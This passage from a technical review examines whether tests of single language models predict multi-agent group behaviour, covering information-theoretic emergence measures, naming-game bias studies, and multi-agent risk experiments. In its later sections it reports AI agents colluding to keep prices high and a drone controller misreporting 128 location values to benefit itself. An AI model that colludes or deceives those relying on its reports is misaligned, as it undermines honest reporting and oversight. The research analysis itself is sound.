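To apply PID to emergence, researchers treat the agents' present states as the sources and the group's next state as the target. In *Reconciling emergences*, Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) call a macro variable causally emergent if it carries information about the group's future that no single member's present state carries. They prove that a group has such a variable if and only if its members' present states carry synergy about the group's next state.

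The clearest example from Rosas and colleagues uses parity, meaning whether a number is odd or even. Suppose ten agents answer A or B at random in each round, except that the number of A's keeps its parity from one round to the next with probability 0.9. The parity in one round then provides 0.53 bits of information about the parity in the next, but the answers of any nine or fewer agents predict nothing. The researchers call this *causal decoupling*, because the whole predicts its own future while the parts have no predictive power. If the parity instead determined agent 1's next answer, they would call it downward causation.

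Anyone who knows all ten answers can work out the parity, so it adds nothing to the complete record. The theory concerns a version of claim (b) from the opening section, that studying members separately does not predict the group. In this version, the researcher observes each member inside the group, so a positive result is evidence that the group's behavior is spread across its members, not evidence for strong emergence. Rosas and colleagues say that their theory is about predictive power, not about whether something can be explained.

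Riedl and Rosas describe three tests:

- *Emergence capacity* is the synergy that two agents' present states carry about their joint next state. Researchers calculate it for every pair and take the median.
- *The unique-information criterion* applies the definition directly: a chosen macro variable must have unique information about the group's next state, compared with each agent alone. It requires the statistics of the whole group, which are often out of reach.
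- *The practical criterion* is easier to calculate. It takes what a macro variable V predicts about its own next value and subtracts what each agent predicts about that value:

Ψ = I(V now; V next) − Σ I(agent *k* now; V next)

If Ψ is positive, V is causally emergent under any redundancy rule. The parity example scores 0.53 bits on this test but zero on emergence capacity, because nothing can be predicted from any pair of agents.

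A negative Ψ is inconclusive, because the sum it subtracts counts shared information once for every agent that has it. Suppose we observe many groups of ten agents, with half the groups settled on A and half on B. A group's shared opinion perfectly predicts its own next value, which gives one bit of information. Each agent's opinion gives the same bit, so Ψ = 1 − 10 = −9.

This overcounting can hide real synergy. Suppose each agent also answers a second question, and the ten answers to it are random except that their parity stays the same from one step to the next. Let V consist of the shared opinion and the parity. V predicts its own next value perfectly, which gives two bits, one of them purely synergistic. But Ψ still subtracts the shared bit once for each of the ten agents, so Ψ = 2 − 10 = −8.

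*Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (Sas, Rosas and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by adding back *n* − 1 times the information that all *n* agents share. In these two examples the correction is 9 bits, which raises the scores to their correct values, 0 and 1. Further corrections add back the information that smaller subgroups share. The first correction raised the average Ψ from −1.39 to 0.66 in a simulated flock of ten birds that circled tightly together, and from −0.01 to 0.98 in real schools of ten fish.

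The corrections can also change which group looks most emergent. A loose flock scored highest and the tight flock lowest without them, but the tight flock scored highest once all of them were applied. The corrected scores also depend on a redundancy rule, unlike the original Ψ.

A positive Ψ has a different weakness, since it can occur without any interaction. Suppose ten agents choose A or B by coin flip, never communicate and never change their minds. The number of agents holding A then predicts its own future value perfectly, which amounts to 2.71 bits of information. Each agent's opinion provides only 0.08 bits about that number, so Ψ is 1.94 bits. The count is causally emergent by definition, even though the agents behave just as they would alone. Riedl and Rosas therefore ask researchers to show that their result came from interaction rather than, for example, habits that persist from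 round to round.

The results also depend on what counts as a part. In the exclusive-or example, we could describe the same two answers by stating whether they differ and what agent 1 said. Whether they differ is enough to predict the third agent's answer, so the synergy becomes unique information. Mediano and colleagues reply that a theory about parts and wholes ought to depend on the parts. This is a good answer for groups of agents, where separate contexts make the division natural. It is less helpful when one agent calls others as subroutines and a researcher has to decide whether they are one part or several.

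The practical criterion also requires choosing V. Riedl and Rosas mention recent work in which a program learns V by maximizing Ψ. Such a search may find a variable that scores well by luck, so the variable should be scored on data not used in the search. Rosas and colleagues took this precaution when they trained a model to predict a macaque's wrist position from 64 electrodes on its brain, then found a positive Ψ on recordings they had kept aside.

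### Ten agents and a hidden number

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, applied these methods to groups of language models playing a number game that other researchers had developed for human groups. Ten agents each choose a whole number from 0 to 50, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. No agent sees the others' guesses or knows how many others there are. After each round, all the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

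Agents that reason alike tend to get stuck. Suppose ten agents must make their guesses add up to 87. If everyone guesses 8, the total is 80, which is too low. If everyone then guesses 9, the total is 90, which is too high. The group can succeed if seven agents guess 9 and three guess 8, but nobody can assign these roles.

In preliminary runs with 7,150 groups of 3 to 15 agents, each additional member reduced the odds of success by about 8%. Riedl chose groups of ten for the main experiment because that size appeared hardest. The main experiment used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and had three conditions with 200 groups each. The *plain* prompt contained an instruction to guess the midpoint of the range still possible. The *persona* prompt added a short biography, such as that of a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. The third, often called a theory-of-mind prompt, kept the biography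 and added an instruction to consider what others might guess and adjust one's own guess to complement the group.

Riedl measured each guess as a deviation from an equal share of the target, and used the group's total error as the macro variable. In the main analysis, Riedl recorded each value only as high or low to keep the number of states small. Riedl used emergence capacity and the practical criterion, but replaced the unique-information criterion with a test of how well three agents' deviations together predict the group's next error.

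The prompts made no significant difference to the overall success rate. They did affect the information measures:

| Result | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant emergence capacity | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Practical criterion above shuffled data | p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | p = 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | p = 0.02 |
| Three agents predict the next group error | p = 0.97 | p = 0.85 | p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

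Here *p* is the probability of a result at least this strong if the real groups did not exceed the comparison data.

Only groups with the third prompt passed the test on triplets. Riedl calls these groups stable and the other two conditions chaotic. Even with the third prompt, the best two agents in a triplet predicted the group error about as well as all three. Riedl attributes this to each agent adjusting to the group's total, since it cannot observe the others individually. The agents also differed from one another more consistently when they had personas, and most consistently with the third prompt.

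The word "stable" may overstate what the test can show, because of how Riedl corrected the scores. The correction subtracts the typical score of the same data after shuffling blocks of two rounds. Suppose a group alternates perfectly between too high and too low. Its next error is entirely predictable, but every block of two rounds looks the same, so shuffling the blocks changes nothing and the corrected score is zero. A score near zero can come from regular oscillation as well as from chaos.

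### What the controls rule out

Estimates of mutual information tend to be too high when a run is short and gives few observations. If two agents flipped coins for 20 rounds, their joint present state would appear to provide roughly 0.3 bits about their joint next state, although the true figure is zero. Under the smaller-of-two rule, about 0.2 bits of this would look like synergy. The same bias has the opposite effect on the practical criterion. With 20 rounds, it lowers Ψ by about 0.3 bits, because the ten subtracted terms are all too high.

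Riedl dealt with this by smoothing the estimates and comparing each group with shuffled versions of its own data. One shuffle swapped guesses among the agents within each round, which broke up stable roles. Another reordered blocks of rounds. According to the appendix, it moved all the agents' guesses together, so it broke up each agent's own habits as well as its responses to the group. But habits alone can produce a positive score. The redundancy measure in Riedl's main analysis, like the smaller-of-two rule, assigns one bit of synergy to two agents that never interact and only repeat themselves.

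Riedl therefore added stricter controls. One removed steady trends from each agent's guesses. Another subtracted the behavior of simple programs that use the feedback to run a binary search, with no provision for different roles. This baseline is especially important because the feedback depends on the total of all the guesses, which links even agents that never reason about one another.

The practical criterion remained positive under both controls, but the effect was small. With trends removed, the median was 0.07 bits, compared with one bit for perfectly predicting whether an error would be high or low. The conclusion about emergence capacity depended on the control. When Riedl divided guesses into three levels instead of two and removed trends, the plain and persona groups passed and the third-prompt groups failed (p = 0.99). In the comparison with the binary-search programs, only the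 third-prompt groups passed (p = 0.025). Riedl gives more weight to this comparison, which is reasonable because it comes closest to ruling out feedback-following. But the third-prompt groups' pass is one result among many, and its p-value is not very low.

### When the pool is significant and the groups are not

On the practical criterion, only about 3.5% of the individual groups had a p-value below 0.05, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance. Yet when Riedl pooled the p-values using Fisher's method, a standard technique, the combined p-value was below 10⁻¹⁶, both overall and within each condition.

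These two findings can both be correct, because Fisher's method uses every p-value, not just those below 0.05. By chance alone, the p-values would have a geometric mean of about 0.37. A pooled p-value below 10⁻¹⁶ from 200 groups requires a geometric mean of about 0.18 or lower. This can happen if nearly all the groups lean slightly in the same direction and hardly any lean strongly.

However, a small effect in every group does not explain the 3.5%. In a well-calibrated test, an effect big enough to produce that pooled result would give about one group in six a p-value below 0.05. So the real scores probably vary less from group to group than expected from the shuffled data, which means the shuffled data differ from the real data in more than the feature of interest. Alternatively, a program may record a p-value of exactly zero if none of a few hundred shuffles matches the real score, and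 a single zero makes Fisher's statistic infinite.

The pooled result is good evidence that real groups differ systematically from shuffled ones, but it does not identify any particular group as emergent or, by itself, show that the difference comes from coordination. The evidence is also weaker with fewer rounds. With only the first 15 rounds, about 5% of groups were significant and the pooled p-value was 2.7 × 10⁻⁶. With only the first ten, the result was significant only for the third prompt (p = 0.028).

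### Does synergy help a group succeed?

Whether synergy helps groups succeed is hard to tell from these data, because groups stop playing once they succeed. Struggling groups have more time to develop complicated patterns, which could make synergy look harmful. Riedl therefore measured synergy and redundancy over only the first ten rounds, and used a weighting method to account for the 23% of groups that finished sooner.

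Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but their interaction did (coefficient 0.24, p = 0.014). Synergy helped more in groups that also had more redundancy, and vice versa. Riedl interprets this to mean that agents need to share a goal and also contribute different things toward it. This fits the game, since a group aiming at 87 needs everyone near 8 or 9 but not all on the same number.

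The evidence for this interpretation is thin. Riedl assigned the prompts at random but could not assign synergy, so other features of the groups may explain the association. When he analyzed whether the third prompt improved success by increasing synergy, the result just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.053). That result also fits poorly with the main analysis, where significant emergence capacity was least common under the third prompt.

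Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, using 100 groups per condition:

| Model | Success, plain | Success, persona | Success, thinking about others | Practical criterion, pooled p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% | 0.015 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% | 0.66 |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% | 0.0002 |

Pooled emergence capacity was significant for all four models, including Llama 3.1 8B, whose groups nearly always failed. Most of those groups swung between too high and too low and never divided up the work. A positive score can therefore occur even when coordination is very poor.

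Qwen3, a reasoning model, had a different problem. After feedback that 8 was too low and 9 was too high, it often reread the instructions repeatedly because it did not account for possible changes in the other agents' guesses. Riedl had to add a line telling agents to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering.

All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them. Because the smallest model behaved so differently from the rest, the figures may not hold for current models. The prompts may also have less effect on a model that infers without them that the group needs different guesses.

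### Should "emergent" mean synergistic?

Riedl and Rosas want researchers to stop applying "emergence" and "synergy" to every group that does surprisingly well. They propose calling a system's behavior emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. They would apply this criterion to the parts of a single network, to groups of agents and to people working with AI. Researchers would have to state their choice of parts, target, time step and redundancy measure, and ideally show that the result holds under other choices.

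This would make claims of emergence much easier to check, because a critic could change a specific choice and see whether the synergy disappears. Riedl and Rosas also warn that synergy in observed data does not establish causation, and that a simple mechanism may produce behavior that depends on many agents jointly.

But the proposal excludes some of the best-known examples of emergence. Once ten agents have settled on a shared name for an object, the name any one of them uses is enough to predict what the others will call it. The convention is pure redundancy, so by this criterion the settled group's behavior is not emergent. Yet nobody chose the name for the group, and tests of isolated agents might not have predicted it. Riedl and Rosas could answer that agreement differs from complementary contributions, and that using one word for both causes confusion. That is a good reason to measure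 them separately, but it does not show that only synergy should count as emergence.

Riedl and Rosas's treatment of human-AI teams raises another difficulty, because they count it as synergy even when the AI merely draws out something the person already knew. They discuss an experiment by Riedl and Weidmann in which people answered questions alone and with an AI. People did better with the AI even on questions that it could not solve by itself. Riedl and Rosas argue that the AI had almost no information about these answers, so the improvement must be synergy.

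Suppose, however, that the AI always sends the same message, "Check your work," and people do better as a result. A message that never varies carries no information, so the synergy between the person's answer and the message is zero by definition. Better performance therefore does not by itself show synergy, even when a group of agents outperforms each of its members.

### Observing a group and intervening on it

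Hoel objects that any theory based on mutual information measures the data rather than the causes. Even agents that copy messages perfectly show little mutual information between rounds if the messages hardly vary, as in the earlier case of a group that has already agreed.

Mediano and colleagues reply that their formulas work with both experimental and observational data. If researchers set the agents' states and record what follows, the formulas' quantities can describe causal effects, under some further technical conditions. If researchers only observe the agents, the same quantities describe prediction. The two kinds of analysis agree when the data include every relevant variable. Rosas and colleagues also object that Hoel's approach may count transitions that the system never makes, because it gives all states equal weight.

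For groups of language models, this is partly a choice about which experiment to run. Riedl's random assignment of prompts is an intervention, so it supports the claim that prompts changed the scores. Within a condition, the scores still come from guesses that the agents made on their own. A researcher could instead replace those guesses with random ones, send the resulting feedback and record what the agents do next. In this game, one agent's guess can affect the others only through the feedback "too high" or "too low", so raising a guess by 3 changes the other agents' next prompts only if the total reaches or crosses the target.

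## Do tests of one language model predict what many will do together?

The easiest way to predict how a group will behave is to test one member and assume the group will act the same way. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) examined this approach in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, using a game simple enough that they could measure everything a model might do in it.

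### The naming game

In a *naming game*, agents try to agree on a word without anyone directing them. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words without seeing the other's pick. Each gains 100 points if the words match and loses 50 if they don't. An agent remembers both players' words and the points from its last five rounds. The earlier experiments on group-level biases used the same game.

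The prompt describes a game between Player 1 and Player 2, lists the rounds in Player 1's memory, and asks the model which word Player 1 should pick next. It uses the third person to avoid triggering the models' safety training. The prompt does not tell an agent that it belongs to a group, so the rest of the group can influence the agent only through the ten words in its memory.

Each round has four possible results because each of the two players picks one of two words. An agent that remembers *h* rounds can therefore be in any of 4ʰ states. Adding these up for memories of zero to five rounds gives 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 possible states.

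The study used four models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's Qwen QwQ-32B. All the agents in a group ran the same model. The eleven word pairs included "her" and "his", "old" and "young", and "straight" and "gay". The researchers chose pairs on which language models had been especially prone to bias in earlier work, so the results do not show how common collective bias is for ordinary words.

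### Replacing a model with a table

To produce text, a language model scores every possible next word or piece of a word. The prompt fixes the format of the answer, so the agent's chosen word always appears in the same place. Flint and colleagues converted the scores of the two allowed words at that place into probabilities. They did this for all 1,365 possible memories, which gave them a table of the agent's entire policy in this game. A simulated agent looks up its current memory in the table and draws a word with the listed probability, so thousands of agents can be simulated without calling the model again.

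In the preprint version of their study, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) describe two checks on this substitution. First, they had Phi-4 write out its answer for the pair "his" and "her" 1,000 times for each of the 64 possible three-round memories. The frequencies differed significantly from the table in 4 of the 64 cases, and chance alone would produce about three. Second, they ran groups of live models for three combinations of model and word pair, and compared how often the live and simulated groups settled on each word. The results agreed closely at each group size, but with only 20 to 50 live runs per size, a difference of a few percentage points would have gone unnoticed.

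The check with live groups matters more because small errors at single steps can add up over a run, as in the earlier example of the stubborn agent. *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (2026) adds that one wrong decision can also change later situations.

### Amplified, created and reversed biases

Flint and colleagues define individual bias as an agent's preference for one word when its memory is empty. Collective bias is the share of runs in which the group settles on that word. With 24 agents and 1,000 runs for each combination of model and word pair, they found three kinds of mismatch:

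- Groups amplified a bias. Single agents leaned toward "Mexican" over "American", and groups favored it more strongly.
- Groups created a bias. Single agents had no preference between "White" and "African", but groups favored "African".
- Groups reversed a bias. Single agents leaned toward "straight" over "gay", but groups favored "gay".

All three examples occurred with both Llama and GPT-4o, but the strength of the effect varied a lot. Llama groups settled on the same word in almost every run, while GPT-4o groups showed only mild collective biases.

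The pair "her" and "his" provides the best evidence that first choices are not enough to predict what a group will do. All four models had nearly the same individual bias on this pair and used the same protocol, yet Qwen and Phi groups favored "her", and GPT-4o and Llama groups favored "his". No formula that uses only the protocol and the first choice could have predicted all four outcomes.

Older mathematical versions of the game, which give each agent a fixed bias regardless of its memory, produce amplification but not the other two mismatches. Phi groups came closest to their predictions, but still differed greatly from them on five of the eleven pairs.

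### How neutral agents can form a biased group

A smaller version of the game shows how a bias can arise even when agents' first choices show none. Suppose agents remember only their last round. An agent repeats its word after a match. After a mismatch, an agent that said A switches to B with probability 0.7, while one that said B switches to A with probability 0.5. An agent with an empty memory chooses A or B with equal probability, so a test of its first choice finds no bias.

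When two of these agents play each other repeatedly, they match on A in the first round with probability 1/4, match on B with probability 1/4, and otherwise disagree. After a disagreement, they both say A in the next round with probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, both say B with probability 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, and otherwise disagree again. Disagreements therefore end with both agents saying B 70% of the time, and the pair ends on B with probability 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.60. This bias comes entirely from how the agents respond to a mismatch, so testing an agent with an empty memory would not reveal it.

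Now suppose the agents' first choice is A with probability 0.7 and everything else stays the same. A pair then ends on A with probability 0.49 + 0.42 × 0.3 ≈ 0.62. Tests of one agent and of two agents would both point to A, but a very large group of the same agents ends on B.

### More agents, less chance

Flint and colleagues found that size matters in much the same way for language models. They ran GPT-4o agents on the pair "White" and "African", on which single agents are neutral:

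| Agents in the group | Probability of settling on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.599 |
| 10 | 0.720 |
| 100 | 0.981 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 |

In a small group, a few lucky matches early on can fill most agents' memories with one word, and the group then settles on it. In a large group, such accidents largely cancel out, and the average effect of the policy pushes every run the same way. The copying model has no such push, so its odds do not depend on the number of agents.

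The group size at which the outcome becomes certain varies widely. Two agents were enough for Llama on "short" and "tall", but chance still affected Qwen groups on "Black" and "White" at around 10,000 agents. Size can also change which word wins. Llama agents individually preferred "straight", but groups switched to "gay" only at six or more agents. Extrapolating from tests of single agents and a few small groups would therefore have predicted the wrong word for every larger group.

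### The mean-field equation

The large-group behavior follows from a *mean-field theory*, an approximation in which each agent responds to the average state of the group. It becomes exact as a well-mixed group grows without limit. For each possible memory *k*, Flint and colleagues write

d*x*ₖ/d*t* = −*x*ₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ *x*ⱼ *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

The terms have the following meanings:

- *x*ₖ is the share of agents whose memory is *k*. There are 1,365 such shares, and the left-hand side is the rate at which each one changes.
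- −*x*ₖ removes the agents with memory *k* that play another round. The unit of time is chosen so that each agent plays one round per unit on average.
- *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ is the probability that a randomly chosen agent has memory *i* and its partner has memory *j*. Multiplying the two shares is justified only if everyone is equally likely to meet everyone.
- *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is the probability that the agent with memory *i* has memory *k* after this round. The double sum adds up all the ways of arriving at *k*.

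The policy table affects the equation only through *P*, and the protocol determines everything else. Let *q*(*i*) be the probability that an agent with memory *i* says A. If *k* is the memory that results when this agent says A and hears B, then *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) = *q*(*i*)(1 − *q*(*j*)). Like the lumpable descriptions discussed earlier, the equation tracks how many agents have each memory but not which agents they are.

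For the agents that remember only one round, the equations combine into a single one. If *a* is the probability that a randomly chosen agent says A next, then

d*a*/d*t* = −0.2 *a*(1 − *a*)

The 0.2 is the difference between the two switching probabilities, 0.7 and 0.5. The right-hand side is negative for every *a* between 0 and 1, so A declines from any mixed start. If *a* begins at 0.7, it reaches one half after about four rounds per agent and falls below 1% after about 27. If the switching probabilities were equal, *a* would not drift, as in the copying model.

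This equation also shows why large groups can agree quickly. Making the group ten times larger adds only about 12 rounds per agent before the last A disappears. Flint and colleagues likewise found that the typical time to consensus among language models grows with the logarithm of group size. In the copying model, this time grows in proportion to group size.

### Stable consensus and groups that never settle

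A *fixed point* is a set of shares that no longer changes. Full consensus on A is a fixed point if an agent whose memory contains only A always says A again, and the same applies to B. To test whether a consensus is stable, one adds a few dissenters and calculates whether their share shrinks or grows. It shrinks if the largest eigenvalue of a certain matrix is negative. For the one-round agents, this eigenvalue is −0.2 at consensus on B, which is stable, and +0.2 at consensus on A, which is unstable.

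The eigenvalues that Flint and colleagues list in the preprint give the following totals for the 44 combinations of model and word pair:

| Stability of the two consensus states | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Both stable | 32 |
| One stable, one unstable | 8 |
| One with an eigenvalue of practically zero | 3 |
| Both unstable | 1 |

If both consensus states are stable, the word a group settles on depends on where the group starts. Each consensus has a *basin of attraction*, the set of starting points that lead to it. A large group with empty memories always starts at the same point, so it always ends on the same word. GPT-4o groups of 1,000 always settle on "African" from this blank start. But a consensus on "White" is also stable, so a large group whose members had all just spent five rounds agreeing on "White" would keep using it, even if a few of them deviated.

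Some groups never agree on one word. For Llama on "less" and "more", both consensus states are unstable, so a minority using either word grows and both words persist. Large Llama groups also stay mixed on "old" and "young", where one consensus is unstable and the other has an eigenvalue close to zero. Flint and colleagues found the same lasting mixtures in simulations of finite groups. Small Qwen groups also failed to agree on "husband" or "wife" in a small fraction of runs, but larger Qwen groups agreed reliably.

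### What the test has to include

If a test means asking an agent for its first choice, these results support claim (b) from the opening section, that tests of the members in isolation do not predict the group. But the researchers measured all 1,365 probabilities on a single model with no other agents present. They wrote the memories themselves, and the model responded to each one as it would have in a group. So claim (b) is false if a test can include invented memories.

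The study is also strong evidence against claim (c), that the group's behavior does not follow even from full knowledge of its members and their interaction rules. The policy table and the rules for pairing agents were enough to reproduce amplified, created and reversed biases. Flint and colleagues write that collective bias "cannot be reduced to a simple reflection of individual-level tendencies". This is true of the tendencies they measured with an empty memory, but the other 1,364 entries in the table are also individual-level tendencies, and the collective bias does follow from those.

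Measuring the full policy soon becomes impractical, though, like estimating the transition matrices discussed earlier. An agent with five rounds of memory has about 10 billion possible states if there are ten words, and one with ten rounds of memory has about 1.4 million even if there are only two. The researchers also tested a version in which agents gave short reasons for their choices. Groups still created biases that grew with group size, but it is not known whether they also reverse biases in that setting.

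Identical agents and perfect mixing also make the mathematics easier. In a group with several models, the equation would need a separate set of shares for each model. On a network, an agent's memory carries information about its neighbors' memories, so multiplying two shares no longer gives the right probability. The four models date from 2024 and early 2025, and their results differ so much that the winning words and critical sizes probably do not carry over to newer models, but the method does not depend on which models are used.

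### When the number of contacts matters

Baumann and Starnini's successful forecasts, mentioned in the opening section, were for networks of agents without memory. Each of 1,000 agents saw a political post and how many of the accounts it followed had shared it, then decided whether to share it too. The agents ran a small open model from the French company Mistral. To measure their policy, the researchers asked a single agent what it would do if *m* of the *k* accounts it followed had shared the post. They asked each question 200 times, for values of *k* up to 155, which took more than two million queries per post.

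The answers depended on the number of contacts as well as the fraction who had shared the post. When 2 of an agent's 10 contacts had shared it, the agent shared it with a probability of at most 0.01. When 20 of 100 had, the probability was between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post. A test that recorded only "20% of contacts" could not distinguish these cases.

An agent decides again each time another contact shares, so the chances add up. If *f*(*m*, *k*) is the probability of sharing at a single decision, the probability that an agent has shared by the time *m* contacts have done so is

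1 − (1 − *f*(1, *k*)) × (1 − *f*(2, *k*)) × … × (1 − *f*(*m*, *k*))

For example, if an agent has a 0.1 probability of sharing after one contact shares and, if it hasn't yet shared, a 0.5 probability after a second contact does, the probability that it has shared after both is 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55.

The researchers put these probabilities into a mean-field theory designed for networks. It predicted how far each post spread in full simulations with live models, and what share of agents had to share a post at the start for it to suddenly reach most of the network. When the researchers averaged the policy over agents with different numbers of contacts, the predictions were often badly wrong. On a sparse network, a post about gun rights jumped to 73% of the agents when fewer than 2% had shared it at the start, and the averaged policy did not predict this jump. On a network with a few very well-connected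 agents, its average error ranged from 17 to 38 percentage points.

Baumann and Starnini acknowledge that their success was unsurprising, since they had measured everything their agents respond to. But a post about defunding the police spread slightly earlier than the full policy predicted, and on two of the three networks the averaged policy came closer to the live result.

Some good forecasts of groups come from observing groups rather than from testing single agents. El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, studied around 10,000 groups, most with 32 agents, that exchanged messages about mathematics problems or political statements for eight rounds. They used the agents' initial opinions, and equations that physicists developed for magnets, to predict how opinions would change. Their model outperformed standard baselines and worked on types of network it had not been fitted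 to, which is good evidence that the groups follow fairly simple laws. But the researchers estimated the model's parameters from opinion changes in groups they had already observed, so the study doesn't show that anyone could have found those laws by testing one agent.

### Moral judgments before and after discussion

In *MAEBE*, Erisken, Gothard and colleagues (2025) compared single models with groups on 90 moral statements, such as whether one has a duty to share food equally with a stranger in a survival situation. Six small or inexpensive models rated their agreement from 1 to 7. In the main group design, six agents took turns in a shared chat for four rounds, and the researchers used the ratings from the last round. They repeated every statement 12 times with single agents and with groups. They also used a second version of the questions that reversed both the statements and the rating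 scale.

The single-agent baseline was unusually careful. The researchers gave single agents the same prompt as agents in groups, telling them they belonged to a group even though they were working alone. This ensured that differences in wording could not explain differences in the answers. The researchers also compared the first agent to speak in a group with an agent on its own and found no significant difference for any model. Whatever changed after that came from the discussion or from answering repeatedly.

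The changes were mostly small. Erisken and colleagues compared single agents with groups of six copies of the same model, for six models and both versions of the questions. They report in the text that two thirds of these 12 comparisons showed statistically significant differences, but in the table behind that figure, six differences are clear, one is borderline, and five are not significant. The table below gives the size of each difference on a scale where 0 means no shift and values below 0.1 are very small. Its first column of figures shows how often agents explained their answers by pointing to the other agents' opinions, as classified by a language model.

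| Model | Explanations citing other agents | Shift, original questions | Shift, reversed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 62.8% | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.7% | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4o mini | 24.8% | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10.1% | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 4.3% | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.2% | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Erisken and colleagues conclude that one should not infer a group's moral judgments from those of single models. Judging by their figures, though, the average ratings of single models are usually close to those of groups of identical models. Their significance tests also make small differences look more certain than they are, because they treat the six agents in a group as independent even though the agents had just spent four rounds influencing one another.

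However, the test mainly detects a general shift up or down the scale. If discussion pushed some answers toward 1 and others toward 7, the two movements could cancel out. Answers did become more extreme in several groups, most clearly with DeepSeek and Llama. Yet DeepSeek's shift on the original questions is zero, so a group may differ from its members in ways these figures don't show.

The explanations are also a poor guide to how much a group changed its members' answers. Claude agents cited the others most often but barely changed their answers, while Gemini agents almost never cited the others, yet their answers shifted most on the original questions. Groups agreed partly because the researchers had chosen a prompt that led most of them to a single answer after four rounds.

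Mixed groups, with one agent from each model, differed more from the average of the single models. The difference was 0.42 on statements about causing harm for a greater good, the largest in the study, but zero on the reversed versions. Reversing these statements also changed most single models' ratings a lot, so even the single-agent baseline depends heavily on the wording.

The study lacks two useful controls. One would have a single agent reconsider its own answer four times, to separate the effect of the other agents from the effect of thinking again. The other would show a single agent invented discussions, to measure how it responds to different majorities. Without these controls, the study tests whether an agent's first answer predicts the group's behavior, but not whether its policy does.

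### Group failures without a single-agent baseline

In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make the much stronger claim that interaction produces failures that "cannot be reduced to individual agents". They ran 15 scenarios, each designed to reveal a different kind of failure. Several had striking results, but the experiments described here do not compare the group with a suitably tested single agent.

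In one scenario, three sellers who could message one another offered the same product, which cost them 10 per unit, and the cheapest seller won the sale. The researchers counted a run as collusion if prices rose over ten rounds or stayed high. This happened in one of five runs with a basic prompt, in none of five when the prompt recommended valuing long-term returns, and in three of five when it also gave the sellers a patient, long-term personality. With so few runs, even the difference between zero and three could easily be due to chance, since a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in six if the prompts made no difference.

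High prices alone also do not meet Huang and colleagues' definition of collusion, which requires that the sellers' responses make undercutting unprofitable. A single-agent test could examine these responses directly by showing a seller a history of high prices, or one in which a rival has just undercut it, and recording what it charges next. The responses would be the seller's policy, and they might well predict when a group keeps its prices high.

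The clearest result came from five agents that passed a medical case along a chain. The second agent recommended the correct treatment, and the third, prompted to act as a biased senior doctor, recommended a wrong one. The fourth checked for errors, and the fifth made the final decision. The chain chose the wrong treatment in 0 of 10 runs without any mention of the senior doctor's authority. It chose the wrong treatment in all 10 runs when the last two agents' prompts described the senior doctor as highly experienced, even though those prompts also warned that authorities may be wrong.

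This shows that a small change in wording can defeat two safeguards at once, but not that the failure is irreducible. The researchers changed only two agents' prompts. Anyone could give the fourth agent the first three agents' messages, with and without the added wording, see which treatment it supports, and then test the fifth agent the same way. The results in the chain were consistent enough to suggest that a few of these tests would have predicted the failure.

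In another scenario, one drone controller knew the value of every location on a map and had to report these values to a second controller, which could not check them. The first controller misreported 72 of 128 values, often making good locations look worse and then taking them for itself. A test of that controller alone, with only the map and its instructions as input, could produce the first set of reports.

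Majority pressure depends more on the group's composition. In each of 10 runs, a group of agents assessed a false news story. Seven relied on popular sources and three checked facts. A summarizing agent then gave the final verdict, which was wrong in six runs. Huang and colleagues suggest that the summarizer followed the majority. But they did not reverse the proportions or ask one agent to judge all the evidence, so the story may simply have been convincing.

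They did vary the proportions in a second experiment on how to fix a faulty phone. Seven agents supported one solution and three the other, and a moderator initially preferred the minority's solution. The moderator switched to the majority's view in all four runs where the majority was wrong and in three of the four where it was right. This is better evidence that the moderator responds to how many agents support each solution. The result also describes the moderator's policy, which a tester could measure by showing the moderator different majorities, much as Baumann and Starnini varied the number of sharing contacts.

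The conference abstract *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* concludes that safety design should focus on the mechanisms of interaction rather than on the agents. That may be right for markets, where changing the payoff rules could remove the incentive to keep prices high. In the medical chain, however, whether there were ten errors or none depended on the prompts given to two agents.

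## Does tracing individual agents still work as the group grows?

In the medical chain, five agents spoke in a fixed order, so a tester could look for the cause of a wrong decision by examining one agent at a time. When a hundred agents exchange thousands of messages, it is less clear that any one of them makes much difference. In *Flag Game*, Pavlova and Tanaka (2026) studied groups of 4 to 128 agents and concluded that tracing individuals works in small groups but large ones need a theory of the whole population.

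### Guessing a flag from fragments

In the Flag Game, a program picks one of 28 national flags and keeps it hidden. Each agent sees a random piece that covers a sixteenth of the flag and has to name the country. Some pieces fit only one country, while others fit several, such as a piece with only red and white, which could come from the flag of France or Peru. The experimenters know the right answer and control which piece each agent sees, so they can change one agent's evidence and replay the game with everything else fixed.

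The agents communicate under one of three protocols:

- *Pairwise:* at each step, a randomly chosen speaker sends its guess, with or without a short reason, to a randomly chosen listener. Agents remember up to eight messages.
- *Broadcast:* in each round, every agent reports a guess and then sees everyone else's.
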